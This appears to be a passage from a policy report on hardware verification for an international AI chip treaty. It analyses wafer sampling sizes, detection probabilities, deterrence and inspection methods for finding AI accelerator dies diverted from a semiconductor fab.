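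### Violators who want better odds

Few governments would begin a secret programme with a 95% chance of discovery. The next table shows how much a violator could take if it accepted a 50%, or only a 10%, risk.

| Share of wafers tested | Wafers at 50% risk | Usable dies | H100-equivalents | Wafers at 10% risk | Usable dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 692 | 34,600 | 39,000 | 105 | 5,250 |
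| 1% | 68 | 3,400 | 3,900 | 10 | 500 |
| 5% | 13 | 650 | 740 | 2 | 100 |
| 10% | 6 | 300 | 340 | 1 | 50 |

A violator willing to accept a 50% chance of being caught could collect less than a quarter of the dies shown in the first table, and a cautious one could collect about a thirtieth. At 1% sampling, neither could collect 10,000 dies.

If a violator who is caught loses every diverted die but faces no other penalty, each extra wafer adds to the haul but also raises the chance of losing all of it. At 1% sampling, the average gain is highest when the violator takes about 100 wafers, which go undetected 37% of the time. That gain is about 37 wafers, or 1,830 dies. The highest average gain would be about 18,400 dies at 0.1% sampling and about 170 at 10%. These averages are a better guide to what a calculating violator would get away with than the first table, which shows what inspectors cannot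 rule out.

### What a clean sample means

Most samples will probably contain no diverted wafers, and governments will have to decide what to conclude from that. Statisticians use the rule of three in such cases: if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, an upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If all 1,000 sampled wafers are clean, the limit is 0.3%, so up to about 300 of the month's 100,000 wafers could still be diverted. The exact limit, which accounts for sampling without replacement, is 297.

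The 95% means that if the fab had diverted 298 wafers or more, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that a fab with a clean sample has a 95% chance of being honest, because that probability also depends on how likely the state was to cheat in the first place, which inspectors can't learn from the wafers.

Bayes' rule combines the prior suspicion of a diversion with the chance that a sample would miss one. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that the fab diverted 200 wafers this month and a 90% chance that it diverted none. In 1,000 such months, it would expect 100 with a diversion, and a 1% sample would miss about 13 of them. The other 900 months would all produce clean samples. About 13 of the 913 clean samples would therefore come from months with a diversion, so a clean sample should lower the government's suspicion from 10% to about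 1.5%.

The answer changes a great deal with the starting suspicion and with the size of the suspected diversion.

| Suspicion before the sample | After a clean 1% sample, if the suspected diversion is 200 wafers | If it is 20 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 12% | 45% |

A 1% sample would miss a diversion of 20 wafers four times in five, so a government that suspects one learns very little from a clean result. A clean sample would justify 95% belief in the fab's honesty if, for example, the government had initially thought that the fab was equally likely to be honest or to have diverted 298 wafers, with no other possibilities.

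*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far the rule of three can be from a sensible estimate. In one example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new medical imaging dye, so the rule puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors start with 0.15% as their average estimate for the new dye and are 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, then after 167 patients without a reaction they can be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

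The authors also warn that using a cautious limit in further calculations can understate a risk. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% they got using their best estimate of the rate.

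Inspectors could make a similar mistake by adding up the limits for separate fabs or months. If ten fabs the size of the base case each had a clean 1% sample, the limit for all ten together would still be about 298 wafers, because a violator who spread that many over the ten fabs would have had only a 5% chance of ten clean samples. Adding the separate limits would give nearly 3,000 wafers, or 149,000 dies. Similarly, after a clean year of 1% sampling, the limit for the whole year is still 298 wafers, not twelve times that.

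Rival governments are unlikely to agree on how suspicious to be before an inspection, so a treaty body would do better to publish a figure that doesn't depend on this, such as a detection probability. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes how the IAEA calculates this probability to plan an inspection and again afterwards to judge how effective it was. The agency considers many ways of diverting one significant quantity, from emptying a few items to taking a little from each of many, and reports the lowest detection probability among them. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) extends the calculation to amounts from zero to two significant quantities.

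A treaty body could do the same for a fab. If a month of 1% sampling found nothing, it would report that the sample had an 18% chance of catching at least one diverted wafer if 20 had been diverted, an 87% chance if 200 had, and a 99% chance if 460 had. Each government could then combine those figures with its own judgment of how likely diversion was.

### How many dies are gone when inspectors find out?

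A violator may have no fixed target and simply keep diverting wafers until inspectors draw one. At 1% sampling, each diverted wafer has a 1% chance of being tested, so on average 99 wafers get through before inspectors draw one. At 50 dies per wafer, that is 4,950 dies. If inspectors sample a fraction f of wafers, the average number that get through is (1 − f)/f, which works out to about 50,000 dies at 0.1% sampling, 950 at 5% and 450 at 10%.

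The number of wafers that slip through depends heavily on luck. Half the time, a violator facing 1% sampling would get no more than 68 through before inspectors drew one. One time in twenty, it would get 298 or more through.

Inspectors also need time to find out what is on a wafer after they draw it. If the fab diverts 200 wafers a month and results take 30 days, another 200 wafers, carrying 10,000 dies, leave during the wait. This raises the average haul from 99 wafers to 299, or about 15,000 dies, with two-thirds of it due to the delay. The table gives the average haul in dies for three diversion rates, assuming the violator continues until the results arrive.

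| Wafers diverted a month | 1% sampling, 30-day wait | 1% sampling, 7-day wait | 5% sampling, 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,800 | 5,150 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 14,950 | 7,300 | 10,950 |
| 2,000 | 105,000 | 28,300 | 101,000 |

Larger samples work well against slow diversion but do almost nothing against fast diversion, where only quicker results help. At 200 wafers a month, inspectors would gain more by getting results in a week than by testing five times as many wafers.

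A fab could keep producing undeclared dies after a wafer fails a test, while diplomats decide how to respond. Cochran raised this problem with nuclear inspections in 2005, when the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although a state could turn the metal into bomb parts sooner. He argued that even the time for IAEA staff to report to their board, and for the board to report to the UN Security Council, would exceed the warning time. Accelerator dies take longer to put to use, but two more months of production at 200 wafers a month would add 20,000 dies. A treaty could prevent this by suspending shipments from a fab as soon as one wafer fails a test, if the parties were willing to accept an occasional mistaken suspension.

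Whether the diverted dies are already in use matters as much as how many there are. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses "critical time" for the longest time within which inspectors must detect a violation. For a fab, that might be about 100 days after a wafer leaves, allowing ten weeks for packaging and a month for installation. A violator taking 200 wafers a month would, on average, be discovered about 45 days after the first diverted wafer left, before any of the chips were running. One taking 17 a month would go undetected for almost seven months on average. It would have taken far fewer dies, about 5,800, but about 3,000 of them could already be in use.

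### Would a lower chance of detection be enough to deter?

These figures describe what a violator could get away with, but a government that fears discovery may not try. If p is the detection probability, cheating is worthwhile on average only when (1 − p) times the gain exceeds p times the loss from discovery. At 95%, a loss one nineteenth as large as the gain is enough to deter cheating. At 50% the loss must match the gain, and at 20% it must be four times as large. So 346 tests a month, which give a 50% chance of detection, would deter a government that fears discovery as much as it wants 10,000 dies.

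This is a fair objection to treating 95% as a minimum, but it doesn't show that 50% is safe. A government that expected hidden chips to give it a decisive lead in AI might value them at twenty times the loss from discovery, and it would then cheat even with a 95% chance of detection. And at 346 tests a month, a violator with smaller aims could take 20 wafers with only a 7% chance of detection.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) models how deterrence depends on the time inspectors take to detect a violation. A state gains d for each period in which its violation goes undetected and loses b when inspectors discover it, so it obeys the rules if the expected time to detection is shorter than b/d. In one example, inspectors make a single surprise visit on one of three possible dates and check everything at the end of the fourth period. If the state chooses its best cheating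 strategy, detection takes 11/6 periods on average, so b must exceed 11/6 times d to deter it.

At the fab, the calculation can count wafers instead of periods. With 1% sampling and immediate results, a violator gets 99 wafers (4,950 dies) through on average before discovery. To deter a violator, the loss from discovery must exceed the value of those wafers. With a 30-day wait for results and 200 wafers a month, the average rises to about 15,000 dies.

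The model relies on a final check that is certain to detect any violation. Wafer sampling has no such check, so a violator can take a fixed number of wafers, stop, and hope that none was in the sample. The next table shows how much a violator would have to lose if discovered for 1% sampling to deter diversions of different sizes. It expresses that loss as the number of dies the violator would value equally.

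| Wafers diverted | Chance of discovery | Loss needed if inspectors recover the dies | Loss needed if the violator keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 4,500 dies | 5,500 dies |
| 200 | 87% | 1,500 dies | 11,500 dies |
| 2,000 | almost certain | almost none | 100,000 dies |

If inspectors can recover the diverted dies, small diversions are the hardest to deter, because the risk of discovery is low and the violator usually keeps what it took. Without recovery, large diversions become harder to deter, because once discovery is nearly certain, the violator can take more wafers and get more chips at no extra risk. A treaty that relies on deterrence therefore needs a way to find and seize chips after a test fails, as well as a large enough sample.

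Severe penalties may not make up for very little testing, because a chip treaty can't impose the maximum penalty on a great power, and a threat to respond with war might not be believed. Spengler, of the University of York, traces the idea of relying on penalties to the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1968 that a maximum penalty combined with minimal effort at detection gives the best deterrence. The political scientist George Tsebelis later objected that this holds only if inspectors don't set the chance of detection themselves. If they choose how hard to look, a harsher penalty may lead them to relax because they expect fewer violations. A chip treaty could avoid that problem by writing the sampling fraction into its text. Avenhaus and Krieger similarly assume that international agreement fixes the number of IAEA inspections.

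The greater difficulty is that nobody knows what a government would gain or lose. Avenhaus and Krieger say that inspectors can often estimate these values only very roughly, or not at all. They recall that IAEA administrators once wanted a single detection probability to cover states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Inspectors can still plan without knowing these values, because in many of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, the best plan against a state that cheats is also a good plan for keeping it honest. By the same logic, inspectors at a fab should sample at random whatever the violator's motives, which matter only for deciding how many tests are enough.

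The best argument for accepting less than 95% may be that the violator faces other risks besides sampling. Inspectors could also use the cameras, audits and staff interviews that Scher and Thiergart propose. If these had, for illustration, an independent 30% chance of exposing a diversion, they would raise the overall chance of detection from 50% to 65%, or from 87% to about 91%. The chances would not be fully independent, though, since an operator skilled enough to falsify the product records might well have prepared its staff for interviews.

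## Does it matter whether inspectors draw lots, wafers or single dies?

Inspectors could draw whole lots, single wafers, or single dies cut from wafers. In the base-case fab, a violator who wants 10,000 dies in a month diverts 200 wafers, and inspectors who draw wafers at random need 1,486 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted wafer. Drawing one wafer from each of 1,486 lots works at least as well, however the violator spreads the diverted wafers across lots. Testing every wafer in each chosen lot could take more than 31,000 tests, and testing single dies would take about 8,100.

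These are calculations from the base case, again with a test that never misses an accelerator die.

### How different products share a line

All the wafers in a lot follow exactly the same steps unless engineers are experimenting on some of them, according to *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), an online guide by someone who has worked in a few older fabs. Real lots vary in size. The two standard capacities of a wafer carrier (a FOUP) are 25 and 13 wafers, and a small order may not fill one (Adusumilli and Wright, *Comparative Factory Analysis of Standard FOUP Capacities*, 2004). *Multiple lot in one FOUP(MLiF) control and management in the 300mm Fab* (Chan, Lo and Pan, 2008) reported that 5–10% of unfinished wafers were in lots of fewer than 25, mainly because of machine trouble or engineering experiments.

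A single line can make many products. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) used data from a real fab with over 1,000 machines and more than 100 products. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025 across all its fabs. If the base-case fab made 100 products in equal amounts, it would make 40 lots of each a month, so eight lots of accelerators could pass as one of the smaller products.

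Different products also pass through the same machines, sometimes together. In the factory that Adusumilli and Wright simulated, a furnace can heat as many as four full lots at once, and all products of the same process node can use the same settings. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes machines that work on wafers from two lots at the same time and then return each wafer to its own lot. An accelerator lot with a false name would therefore not stand out beside phone-chip lots.

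Making a single accelerator wafer inside a phone lot would be much harder. The lithography machine would have to change masks for that wafer and change back for the next, at every patterned layer. Making 200 such wafers would add thousands of mask changes to the machine logs. A violator would probably make accelerators in whole lots.

But the wafers might not stay in those lots. Fabs have sorters, which move wafers between carriers, and Chan and colleagues describe operators using them to collect small lots. A violator could finish eight lots of accelerators and then spread the wafers among 200 lots of phone chips before inspectors arrived. Inspectors need a plan that works whether or not the wafers have been spread out.

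### One wafer from each lot, or all 25?

Suppose the 200 diverted wafers fill eight of the month's 4,000 lots. Every wafer in those lots is then an accelerator wafer, so inspectors can tell what a lot contains by testing one wafer. They need to sample at least one of the eight lots, and the same formula as for wafers gives a sample of 1,249 lots. Testing all 25 wafers in each sampled lot would take 31,225 tests instead of 1,249 and give the same chance of detection.

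Inspectors who draw wafers at random from the full list would need 1,486 tests because they would sometimes pick two or more wafers from the same lot. On average, 1,486 random wafers come from about 1,249 different lots. The other 237 tests are repeats, which add no information if every lot contains a single product.

If the violator has spread the wafers one to a lot, repeat tests within a lot are no longer wasted, because each wafer has to be checked separately. Inspectors who take one wafer per lot need 1,486 tests again. Testing whole lots works about as well, requiring 58 lots, or 1,450 wafers.

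The next table holds the number of tests at about 1,486 and changes only how inspectors distribute them.

| Tests | Chance of detection if the diverted wafers fill 8 lots | If there is one in each of 200 lots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,486 wafers from the whole list | 95% | 95% |
| 1 wafer from each of 1,486 lots | 98% | 95% |
| 2 wafers from each of 743 lots | 81% | 95% |
| 5 wafers from each of 297 lots | 46% | 95% |
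| All 25 wafers from each of 59 lots | 11% | 95% |

A violator who knew that inspectors tested whole lots would keep its accelerators together, and the chance of detection would be 11%. If inspectors tested one wafer per lot, the violator would do better to spread the accelerators out, but this would only reduce the chance of detection from 98% to 95%.

If inspectors draw at random from the whole list, the arrangement of the undeclared items makes no difference. Plant-health inspectors have argued about this because pests often cluster, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) has a separate appendix of sample sizes for clustered pests. According to a comment on the draft standard, published by the IPPC, this special method is impractical, and inspectors who draw units at random can calculate the sample size in the usual way however the pests are distributed. That is true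 when inspectors draw single units truly at random, but clustering matters when they open one box and examine everything in it, which is easy to do with a carrier of wafers.

Testing several items from each group makes sense when groups are mixed and expensive to reach. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* calls this two-stage cluster sampling, which means choosing some herds at random and then testing a few random animals in each. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* sets out a plan to test nine animals from each of 62 herds, or 558 animals, to detect a cattle disease present in 5% of herds and in 30% of the animals in an infected herd. Testing one animal per herd would give the same 95% chance of detection with only about 199 animals, but it would require visiting 199 farms.

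Inspectors at a fab have less reason to limit visits than inspectors testing herds, because automated transport can bring them another carrier. The wafers in a lot are also usually alike, whereas most animals in an infected herd are healthy. One wafer per lot is therefore a better starting point than nine.

Smaller carriers would slightly reduce the saving. If the fab used 13-wafer carriers throughout, the diverted wafers would fill 16 of about 7,700 lots, and inspectors would need about 1,310 tests instead of 1,249. If lots differ in size, inspectors should select each lot with a probability proportional to the number of wafers in it. Otherwise a wafer in a full lot would be less likely to be tested than one in a lot of five, and a violator could exploit that.

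### Why testing dies takes more work

Suppose 40% of the fab's wafers carry phone chips, with 600 good dies per wafer, and the other 60% carry accelerators, with 50 good dies per wafer. After cutting, a month's output is about 27 million dies, of which 24 million are phone chips. The 10,000 hidden dies are 0.037% of these, although they came from 0.2% of the wafers. Inspectors would have to test about 8,100 dies for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden die.

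The extra tests are due entirely to the phone chips. If every wafer in the fab carried accelerators, there would be 5 million dies, and inspectors would need about 1,500 tests, almost the same as for wafers. Leaving out the declared accelerators hardly reduces the number of tests on dies, although it saves a lot of work with wafers. Inspectors would still need about 7,200 tests on the dies declared as phone chips, twelve times the 594 needed on the wafers, because a phone wafer gives twelve times as many good dies as an accelerator wafer.

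A single die might be quicker to test than a wafer, which could make up some of the difference. An accelerator die is also about eight times the area of a phone chip, so inspectors could spot one in a tray of phone chips without a laboratory. But the violator would know this and would not leave it in the tray. Inspectors could instead compare the number of phone chips with the number of phone wafers, since 200 relabelled wafers would leave the count 120,000 chips short. However, that is only 0.5% of the month's total, and the fab could blame the shortfall on defects.

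Individual dies are a better unit for tracking accelerators that the fab has declared. The tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten favour requires counting all of these dies, about 3 million a month in this example. Inspectors should sample for relabelled products earlier, while each group of 50 accelerator dies is still one item on the list.

### Wafers that carry more than one product

The estimates so far assume that every diverted wafer carries only accelerators. A violator might instead print one accelerator die on each of 10,000 phone wafers. Each wafer would lose about nine or ten phone chips, a 1.6% reduction that could be mistaken for ordinary variation in yield.

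Spreading the accelerator dies over 10,000 wafers instead of 200 would be a poor choice if inspectors examined whole wafers. One wafer in ten would then contain evidence, and a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even with ten accelerator dies on each of 1,000 wafers, a sample of 298 would give the same chance.

If inspectors looked at only one position on each wafer, they would need to check 1,886 wafers, 65 times as many as if they examined whole wafers. A wafer has about 63 positions for a die of this size, so an inspector who draws an affected wafer has only a 1-in-63 chance of looking in the right place.

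Both figures assume, in the violator's favour, that all 10,000 hidden dies work. At the base case's yield of 50 in 63, the violator would have to print 12,600 dies to get 10,000 working ones. Inspectors would then need to check 23 whole wafers or 1,497 single positions. The 1,497 is close to the usual 1,486 because 12,600 positions take up as much of the fab's silicon as 200 full wafers. When inspectors check single positions, the violator gains almost nothing by spreading the dies out, but inspectors can no longer catch the violator with a very small sample.

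Mixed wafers are routine for prototypes. TSMC's *CyberShuttle* service lets several customers share one set of masks, on processes down to 2 nm, with up to ten runs a month. A mixed wafer is therefore not proof of cheating, and a violator could describe one as a prototype. But shared masks would not produce one accelerator among 62 positions of phone chips. A shared mask prints the same group of designs at every position, so an inspector would find the hidden design at any position they checked. An accelerator near the reticle limit also leaves no room on the mask for another product. To print just one on each phone wafer, the fab would have to change masks for a single exposure, layer after layer, on 10,000 wafers. This seems far less practical than relabelling eight lots.

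### The best unit for the base case

The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detection. A test covers one wafer, or one position on a wafer, in the first four rows and one die in the last row.

| What inspectors test | Diverted wafers fill 8 lots | One diverted wafer in each of 200 lots | One hidden die on each of 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole wafer per lot | 1,249 | 1,486 | 29 |
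| Whole wafers from the full list | 1,486 | 1,486 | 29 |
| One position on each wafer, from the full list | 1,486 | 1,486 | 1,886 |
| Every wafer in each chosen lot | 31,225 | 1,450 | 725 if the wafers fill 400 lots |
| Single dies after cutting | about 8,100 | about 8,100 | about 8,100 |

In the base case, inspectors should plan to take one wafer from each of 1,486 lots rather than 1,249, because they cannot be sure that the violator has left its wafers together. If they can limit the sample to non-AI products, which make up 1,600 lots under the 2026 product mix, they would take one wafer from each of 594. Sampling by lot reduces the sample size only modestly in either case, so a treaty body with a list of wafers but no reliable record of lots could still use an ordinary random sample.

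Inspectors could check one position on each of the 1,486 wafers and examine only 29 of those wafers in full. The single checks would catch full wafers of accelerators with the usual 95% probability. If one die were hidden on each of 10,000 wafers, the two methods together would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Lu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for nuclear material. Inspectors measure many items with a crude instrument, to find those from which a state has taken a large share of the material, and fewer items with more sensitive instruments, to find small losses spread over many items.

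Sampling from every lot, rather than drawing wafers at random, matters more when inspectors need to detect a smaller number of hidden dies. A violator who wants only 1,000 dies needs 20 wafers, which could travel as a single part-filled lot. Testing one wafer from every lot in the fab, about 4,000 tests, would be certain to find that lot, whereas a random draw of wafers needs 13,910 tests for a 95% chance. But if the violator used a sorter to spread the 20 wafers among 20 lots, the 4,000 tests would have only a 56% chance of finding one. Inspectors could rely on 4,000 tests only if they took their wafers before the operator could rearrange them, or had their own record of every sorter move.

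## What would be tested on each wafer, and how much work is that?

In the base case, a relabelled accelerator wafer should be easy to recognise because its dies are about eight times the area of a phone processor's. A camera at the end of the line could identify one in seconds and could check every finished wafer instead of a sample. Accelerators built from small dies might pass this check, so inspectors would also need infrared photographs of a random sample of perhaps 1,200 wafers a month. Electron microscopy can show individual transistors, but it is slow and destroys what it examines, so inspectors should keep it for disputed wafers.

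The sample sizes, staffing and costs below are calculations from the base case. The times per wafer are rough assumptions unless the text names a source.

### Measuring the dies

Narrow strips, where the saw will cut, separate the dies on a finished wafer. Accelerator dies of 26 by 33 mm fit at most eleven to a row, while square phone processors of 100 mm² fit 29, so anyone could tell the two apart without a microscope. The surface contacts are another clue, because an accelerator needs thousands of closely spaced connections to its high-bandwidth memory.

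On average, a wafer leaves the base-case fab every 26 seconds. One camera station could keep up if the fab's robots brought it the wafers. It would measure each die and compare the result with the size of the product named on the list. The test is non-destructive and reveals little confidential information, because anyone who buys a chip can measure it. However, inspectors would learn the die sizes of products that are not yet on sale.

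*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) considers fabs that secretly add circuits to a customer's design. It assumes that such a fab would not enlarge the chip, because a change in size is "readily caught by defenders". The defender is a customer who already has the design. Inspectors may not have it, but they would hardly need it to notice an eightfold difference in area.

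Screening every wafer helps most against small diversions. If a violator diverts 20 wafers, a random sample of 1,486 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. A camera that saw every wafer and had a 90% chance of recognising each diverted one would almost certainly catch at least one of the 20, provided that its mistakes were independent. They would not be if the violator had found a disguise that worked every time.

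A fab could disguise a large die by printing false cutting lines on the top layer, so that a 26 by 33 mm die looks like six 13 by 11 mm dies. More simply, it could declare the wafer as a product that also has large dies, such as a network switch or a top gaming graphics chip. In both cases, inspectors would have to look at the circuits underneath.

### Photographing the circuits through the back

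A photograph of a chip's front often shows little of its circuits, because a metal grid that distributes power covers the logic. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips through the back instead. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang removed the infrared-blocking filters from ordinary digital cameras, lit the backs of chips with 1,070 nm light, and recorded the reflection from the lowest metal layers. He reports exposures of several seconds.

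His picture of a touchscreen controller from an older iPhone shows its memory arrays, data converters and areas of logic. The finest visible detail is about a micron across, which is too coarse to show single logic gates but much finer than inspectors would need. The H100's 144 processor blocks share a die of 814 mm², so each is at most about 2 mm across. At 10 microns to a pixel, each block would be roughly 200 pixels wide and the whole die would fit in a 9-megapixel photograph. One such picture should be enough to tell an accelerator from a phone processor, and taking it would not damage the wafer.

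Whole wafers are harder to photograph than the chips Huang used. He estimates that 0.3 mm of silicon passes about 10% of the light at 1,000 nm. A 300 mm wafer is about 0.775 mm thick before the packaging plant thins it, and at the same rate it would pass less than 0.3%. Slightly longer wavelengths pass through more easily, but ordinary camera sensors barely detect them, so inspectors would probably need a purpose-built infrared camera. Some of the newest processes also put power wiring on the back of the wafer, where the metal would block the view. Intel already does this, and TSMC plans to.

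Inspectors also need reference pictures to compare with their own. Huang points out that with a proprietary chip "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for", and hopes that people will build databases of what chips should look like. The operator should not supply the reference pictures, since it could photograph an accelerator and call it a phone processor. For products on open sale, inspectors could buy a few phones or computers and photograph the chips inside. They would need 100 references for a fab with 100 products, and more whenever a design changed. They couldn't buy chips made for armed forces or for a company's own servers, so they would have to test more of those wafers or examine them more closely.

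The photographs would show how a designer has arranged a chip's main blocks. Competitors can learn this once the product is on sale, but inspectors would see it about ten weeks or more earlier.

X-rays are less suitable. Huang notes that silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays used in airport scanners, which can show the size of a die but little of its circuitry. X-ray ptychography can map the transistors without damage, but it needs a light source the size of a building, and few exist.

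### Electrical tests

The fab already tests finished wafers electrically. A tester presses the needles of a probe card onto a die's contacts and runs a program that checks the circuits. Each product needs its own card because the contacts are in different places. Inspectors could ask the fab to run the declared product's test on a sampled wafer. If a wafer declared as phone processors held accelerators instead, the phone processor's card would not line up with the contacts and the wafer would fail at once. To prove the wafer held accelerators, inspectors would need the accelerator's own card and program, which its designer may not want to hand over.

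If each die took a minute, testing one die per wafer would take 1,486 minutes a month, or about 25 hours, plus the time to change probe cards between products. The probe needles leave small marks but do no real harm. The test programs could reveal a lot about how a chip works.

However, the operator owns the tester and its programs, and could make the machine report any result. Huang describes a related weakness in self-tests, where a chip with hidden circuits can also carry circuits that give the right answers. Inspectors should trust a photograph from their own camera more than a pass from the fab's tester.

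### Taking a die apart

A laboratory has to remove a die's layers one by one to see the circuits in full. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this and related reverse-engineering methods. Analysts often begin by cutting through one sample to measure its layers. They then strip a second sample with chemicals, abrasives or ion beams, stopping at each layer to photograph it with a scanning electron microscope. Each image covers only a small area, so software joins the images, lines up the layers, and traces the wires and transistors to reconstruct the circuit.

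The work depends heavily on the operator's skill, and a mistake can ruin the sample, so a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. Karadağ and colleagues do not expect anyone to fully automate the work soon. Only four of the 40 publications they could place by process generation dealt with chips at 22 nm or below, and they conclude that academic laboratories don't seem able to handle the most advanced processes. The review covers only published research, and chip makers, commercial laboratories and intelligence agencies may well be more capable.

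A large die would also take a long time to photograph. If each pixel covers 5 nm by 5 nm and the microscope records ten million pixels a second, one layer of an H100 die would take about 38 days, and a chip has more than a dozen layers. A single square millimetre of one layer would take a little over an hour.

Inspectors only have to find out what kind of chip it is, not recover the full circuit. For that, a laboratory could remove the upper layers from one die and photograph the blocks underneath, which might take a day or two. Checking whether a scanned chip matches its designer's description of the hardware is much harder, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the field's open problems. A treaty would need that check to rule out hidden changes to a chip, but not to find relabelled wafers.

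| Test | What it shows | Time per wafer | What it destroys | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the dies | Size and number of dies | Under 26 seconds | Nothing | Sizes of unreleased chips |
| Infrared photograph | Arrangement of the main blocks | About 10 minutes with handling | Nothing | Floor plans of unreleased chips |
| Electrical test | Whether a die works as the declared product | A minute for one die, plus card changes | Nothing | Test programs |
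| Partial removal of layers | Type of chip, beyond reasonable doubt | A day or two | At least one die | Circuit details and manufacturing methods |
| Full reconstruction | Every wire and transistor | Months or years | Several dies | The whole design |

### Protecting trade secrets

The strongest evidence comes from the tests that a host government is least likely to allow. With an electron microscope, a rival could see how TSMC builds its transistors, which is some of the most valuable information in the industry and what American export controls are meant to protect. Taiwan and the United States would not let Chinese inspectors take dies apart, and China would be just as wary of American inspectors in its own fabs.

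*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests using neutral third parties as verifiers and sharing data in ways that preserve privacy. A neutral laboratory could examine disputed dies and report only whether they were accelerators. For routine tests, the two sides could build the camera together and seal it. The camera would store the reference pictures, compare each wafer with them, and report a match or a mismatch without showing anyone the image. Baker and colleagues propose a similar method for data centres, in which devices vetted by both sides would intercept the traffic between chips and check it against what the owner has declared.

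Both governments would have to trust a sealed camera, however. The host would worry that it leaked pictures, and the inspectors would worry that it had been rigged to miss certain wafers. Measuring the dies is simple enough to avoid most of this problem, which is another reason to start with it.

### Accelerators built from small dies

Designers can also get the computing power of a large die from several small ones. AMD's MI300X, a competitor of the H100, has eight compute dies, each commonly estimated at about 115 mm², on top of four larger base dies made with an older process. A camera check that flags only dies near the reticle limit would miss a wafer of these compute dies, which are only slightly larger than phone processors.

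The small dies also give a violator more computing power per wafer. By the usual formula, about 550 of them fit on a wafer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 490 would be free of defects, enough for 61 MI300X packages. AMD rates the MI300X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1.3 H100-equivalents, so one wafer provides about 80 H100-equivalents, compared with 50 from a wafer of H100 dies. To get 10,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would need to divert 125 wafers instead of 200. It would also need the base dies, but another fab could make those.

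Inspectors can make this harder by checking exact die sizes. A square die of 115 mm² is 10.7 mm on a side and a square die of 100 mm² is 10 mm, so a camera accurate to 0.1 mm could detect the difference. The violator would then have to claim a product of exactly the right size or design an accelerator die to match one. A new leading-edge design takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a determined state could do it.

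The infrared photograph would still reveal such a die, because each MI300X compute die has 40 nearly identical processor blocks, whereas a phone processor is a mixture of different parts. Inspectors could therefore measure every finished wafer and photograph a random sample of those declared as non-AI products. With 125 diverted wafers among 40,000, they would need about 950 photographs a month for a 95% chance of finding one. If the photographs identified only 80% of the diverted wafers sampled, they would need about 1,180.

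### Wafers that are still in production

A wafer near the start of the line has too little pattern on it to identify. A wafer further along can be easier to examine than a finished one, because its newest layer is exposed and the power grid does not yet cover it. *Secure semiconductor wafer inspection utilizing film thickness* (Leobandung, 2022), an IBM patent, describes a trusted system that photographs each new layer and compares it with the design. Once the fab has added the next layer, nobody can check the earlier one again without damaging the wafer, so a dishonest fab could swap the wafer for another.

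To prevent a swap, Leobandung's system would record a layer's thickness at certain points and measure the same points again later, using the pattern of small variations as a fingerprint. If inspectors drew a wafer that was too unfinished to identify, they could measure it this way, leave it in production, and check a month or two later that the finished wafer was the same one. They would want to test the method first, because a patent does not prove that it would work in a busy fab.

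Without a way to return to unfinished wafers, inspectors would need larger samples. If they came every three months and could not identify wafers in the first third of production, they would have to draw about 6,690 wafers per visit instead of 4,460. Inspectors stationed permanently at the fab can wait until each wafer is finished. They lose little by waiting, because the dies still need about ten weeks of testing and packaging.

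### When the test misses a diverted wafer

Test sensitivity is the chance that a test recognises a diverted wafer when one is in the sample. If the sensitivity is q, inspectors find a particular diverted wafer only if they draw it and the test recognises it. The chance of that is q × n/N, and all D diverted wafers escape with probability (1 − qn/N)<sup>D</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for the sample size gives

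n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>) / q

which is the earlier formula divided by the sensitivity. The table gives the number of monthly tests for a 95% chance of detection, with the sample drawn from all 100,000 wafers.

| Test sensitivity | 2,000 diverted wafers | 200 diverted wafers | 20 diverted wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 1,486 | 13,910 |
| 95% | 158 | 1,565 | 14,640 |
| 80% | 187 | 1,860 | 17,390 |
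| 50% | 299 | 2,970 | 27,820 |

Even a poor test only doubles the work, far less than a tenfold stricter goal would add. A quick test with 80% sensitivity would therefore be better than a perfect test that took twice as long.

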